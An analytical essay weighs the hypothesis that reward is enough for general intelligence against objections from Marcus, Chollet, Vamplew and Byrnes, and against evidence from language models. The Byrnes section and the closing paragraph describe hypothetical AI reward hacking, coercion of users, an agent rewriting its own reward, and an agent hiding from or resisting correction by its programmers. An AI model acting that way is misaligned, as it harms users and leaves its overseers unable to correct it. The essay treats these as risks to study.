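The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks people drew the wrong lesson from AlphaGo Zero. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. For a blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be only a minimal learning rule. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, the geometry of the board and tree search, so Marcus considers it an example of "the power of building in the right stuff".

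For comparison, Marcus points to DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no search and received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried that program on Go, failed and never reported the result. That is a guess, but other evidence supports the general point that built-in search matters in Go. AlphaGo Zero played far worse without its search procedure, which DeepMind's programmers had supplied.

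Silver and colleagues accept that an agent can start with some knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions, so evolution has to supply that knowledge. Designers can do the same for an artificial agent. Silver and colleagues expect learning to matter more as environments become richer, because nobody can build in everything an agent might need. MuZero partly fits this expectation. It learned its own model of each game, but its designers built in the search.

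The remaining disagreement is about how much to build in. In 2017 Marcus proposed ten elements that might need to be innate in AI, most of them ways of representing the world. He was right about AlphaGo Zero, but his argument fits later developments less well, because language models have since learned to do a very wide range of tasks without hand-built representations of objects or places.

### Skill and practice

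In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to treating skill as a measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like at one task by building in knowledge or providing unlimited practice. He would instead measure how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had.

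AlphaGo Zero does badly on this measure. Its 40-day version trained on 29 million games. A person who played ten games a day for 40 years would play about 146,000, so the program had roughly 200 times as much practice at Go.

Silver and colleagues largely concede the point about efficiency. They do not guarantee how much experience an agent will need, and call this a challenge for researchers to solve. They also note that an agent can learn from more than its reward, for example by predicting what it will observe next or by watching other agents. EfficientZero showed that an agent can learn from much less experience, at least in Atari games.

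Chollet's argument suggests that learning from reward will stay impractical for work such as drug trials, where each attempt takes months or years and can harm people. But it doesn't rule out that reward could eventually produce general intelligence.

### Several aims and one number

In standard RL, the reward is a scalar, a single number. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that this may suit Go, which has one clear objective, and that a scalar reward can produce knowledge and imitation. But they argue that most decisions outside games involve conflicting aims, and they would give the agent a separate reward for each aim.

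Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible driving styles, which score as follows:

| Driving style | Speed | Safety | Equal weights | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the reward is a weighted average of speed and safety, the balanced style gets 4 and one of the other two gets at least 5, whatever the weights. So the robot will never learn the balanced style.

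But a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted average. The last column is also a single number, and it favours the balanced style. Vamplew and colleagues describe a harder case, in which one aim, such as safety, takes absolute priority over another, such as speed. No single number can rank every option correctly if both aims vary continuously. But 100 × safety + speed works if both are whole numbers and speed stays between 0 and 99. The mathematical objection is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests.

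Their argument about changing priorities is more persuasive. An agent that receives only a combined score can't tell how much of it came from safety. If its owners later decide that safety matters twice as much, the agent has to relearn its behavior, while one that tracked the two aims separately could adjust almost immediately. Silver and colleagues could answer that their agent may learn to predict safety from its other observations. That would work, but the agent would then be tracking separate aims, much as Vamplew and colleagues recommend.

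Both groups cite biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success, which looks like a single reward, but animals don't calculate their own reproductive success. They have separate drives, such as pain and hunger. Vamplew and colleagues point out that pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days.

### Who can write the reward

Vamplew and colleagues also warn that an AGI built to maximize one number would be dangerous. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, makes the most detailed version of this objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that future powerful AI will consist of RL agents, but argues that nobody knows which reward to give them.

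Silver and Sutton had sketched an answer in which a neural network would choose the reward to suit the user's goal. If a user asked to get fitter, for example, the network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. It would then adjust that choice over time according to how satisfied the user was. They call this optimization on two levels, with human feedback at the top level and measurements from the world at the lower one.

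Byrnes replies that an agent could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker to raise the step count, force the user to exercise, or pressure the user into giving good feedback. The network might choose among combinations of 100 measurements, but a cleverer way of choosing doesn't help if an agent that pursued any of those combinations hard enough would do something terrible.

Even a perfect reward might not be enough, because an agent that plans ahead judges its plans by its value function, which may be wrong about new situations. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though taking it would feel rewarding. An AI could similarly act against the reward its programmers wrote, and might change that reward to match what it already values.

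Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards step by step, as they do when they see someone gaming a target, though they admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They add that real-world experiments take time, which may slow a self-improving AI. Byrnes accepts that correction works today. If a boat goes in circles, its programmers can stop it and change the reward. But he argues that an agent good enough at planning would foresee the correction and treat it as one more obstacle, perhaps by hiding what it was doing.

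No experiment has settled whether correction would fail in this way, and Byrnes's argument concerns agents that learn almost everything from reward. He thinks today's language models are safer because they learn most of their behaviour from human text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, also from 2025, he expects failures of this kind to "come roaring back" under a new type of AI, because programmers write RL rewards in code rather than ordinary language. His argument doesn't contradict the claim that reward can produce general intelligence, but if he is right, the danger grows as Silver and Sutton's programme succeeds.

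### Hassabis's combination

Hassabis takes a position between the two camps. In March 2026 he wrote that three things together would be critical for AGI: the general world models of Google DeepMind's Gemini, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialized tools. A world model is a representation of how things behave, and Gemini learns it from text, images, audio, video and code. He suggests, for example, that a model could use AlphaFold, the company's protein program, as a tool when it needs a protein's structure.

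This resembles the AlphaGo of 2016, which used search to improve on moves learned from people. Without its value network, that program used nothing learned from self-play, but search with rollouts still made it 899 Elo points stronger than the imitation network alone. So search can make a system much better than its imitation of people, without learning from reward.

AlphaGo's search used exact rules, though, whereas a world model makes mistakes. Even for MuZero, planning with a learned model helped much less in Atari than in Go. Hassabis is also describing his own company's products, so his forecast is partly a business plan. His colleague Tim Genewein considers more routes from AGI to superintelligence. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself.

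### Which side the language models support

The most general systems so far became broad by learning to predict human text, and their developers added reinforcement learning afterwards. People who think reward is enough for general intelligence and people who doubt it can both cite this history as support.

Supporters of reward can point to the second stage of training, in which RL alone raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics contest about fivefold. Silver and colleagues had argued in 2021 that prediction gives an agent no principle for choosing actions, and that stored data mostly helps with problems it already shows how to solve. They wrote that a large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts would hardly show how to build a nut harvester. They also counted teachers and libraries as parts of the environment that a good agent would use, so learning from human writing need not contradict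 their hypothesis.

Critics can point out that models could translate, write and program before RL played a large part in their training. Silver and colleagues suggested that one reward in one complex environment should be enough for general intelligence, and nobody has built a broadly capable system that way. They also doubted that language modelling alone would produce the full range of linguistic abilities, but it has produced more of them than their paper would have led most readers to expect.

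The history counts against the idea that reward is the quickest way to broad ability, but it doesn't refute the claim that reward is *enough*, because people succeeding by another route doesn't show that reward alone would fail. It also counts against the idea that imitation is all anyone needs, since developers found large gains by going beyond imitation.

The mixed approach has made very fast progress on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents varied, real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models, so the best agent still falls short on most projects.

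The same month, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude. Claude was first trained on human text, so its part in the proof weakens any claim that starting from such text confines AI to what humans already know. However, Silver and Sutton claimed a limit only for imitation alone, and Claude's training also includes RL.

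Models also make mistakes on questions that people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Some of that drop may come from random errors, because a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would get five in a row right only 86% of the time. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning reduced those errors much less than it did errors on text.

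Silver and Sutton could attribute the models' weak perception to a lack of direct experience, Marcus to a lack of built-in knowledge about objects and space, and Hassabis to an immature world model. The test can't show which explanation is right, because all the models combine many kinds of training.

### Observations that would separate the positions

Some future results would be much harder for every camp to claim.

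| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| An agent that never trained on human data becomes competent at many unrelated jobs | Silver and Sutton are right about reward |
| RL on mathematics and code brings equal gains on work that no program can check | Reward can build general ability, even if text comes first |
| Those gains stay within mathematics and code | RL mainly adds skill where checking is cheap |
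| A system learns an unfamiliar job with about as much practice as a person needs | Chollet's objection no longer applies to it |
| Removing hand-built search and tools hardly weakens the best systems | Hassabis and Marcus overrate those parts |

The first result would nearly settle the question, but its absence proves little, because Silver and colleagues never said how much experience such an agent would need. Ineffable or Oak Lab could produce that result only by training without human data, and a company under pressure to succeed has good reasons to use some.

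AI developers could test the second and third now by training copies of one base model with different amounts of RL on checkable problems, then comparing the copies on freelance projects that need human judges. Public results for finished models can't replace this test, because each new release changes the training text, the RL and the tools at once.

Byrnes's worry is harder to test. An informative test would require an agent that understands that its programmers are about to change its reward and has a real chance to prevent it. Open resistance would support Byrnes, but if the agent cooperated, the programmers would still have to work out whether it accepted the change or was waiting for a better opportunity to resist.
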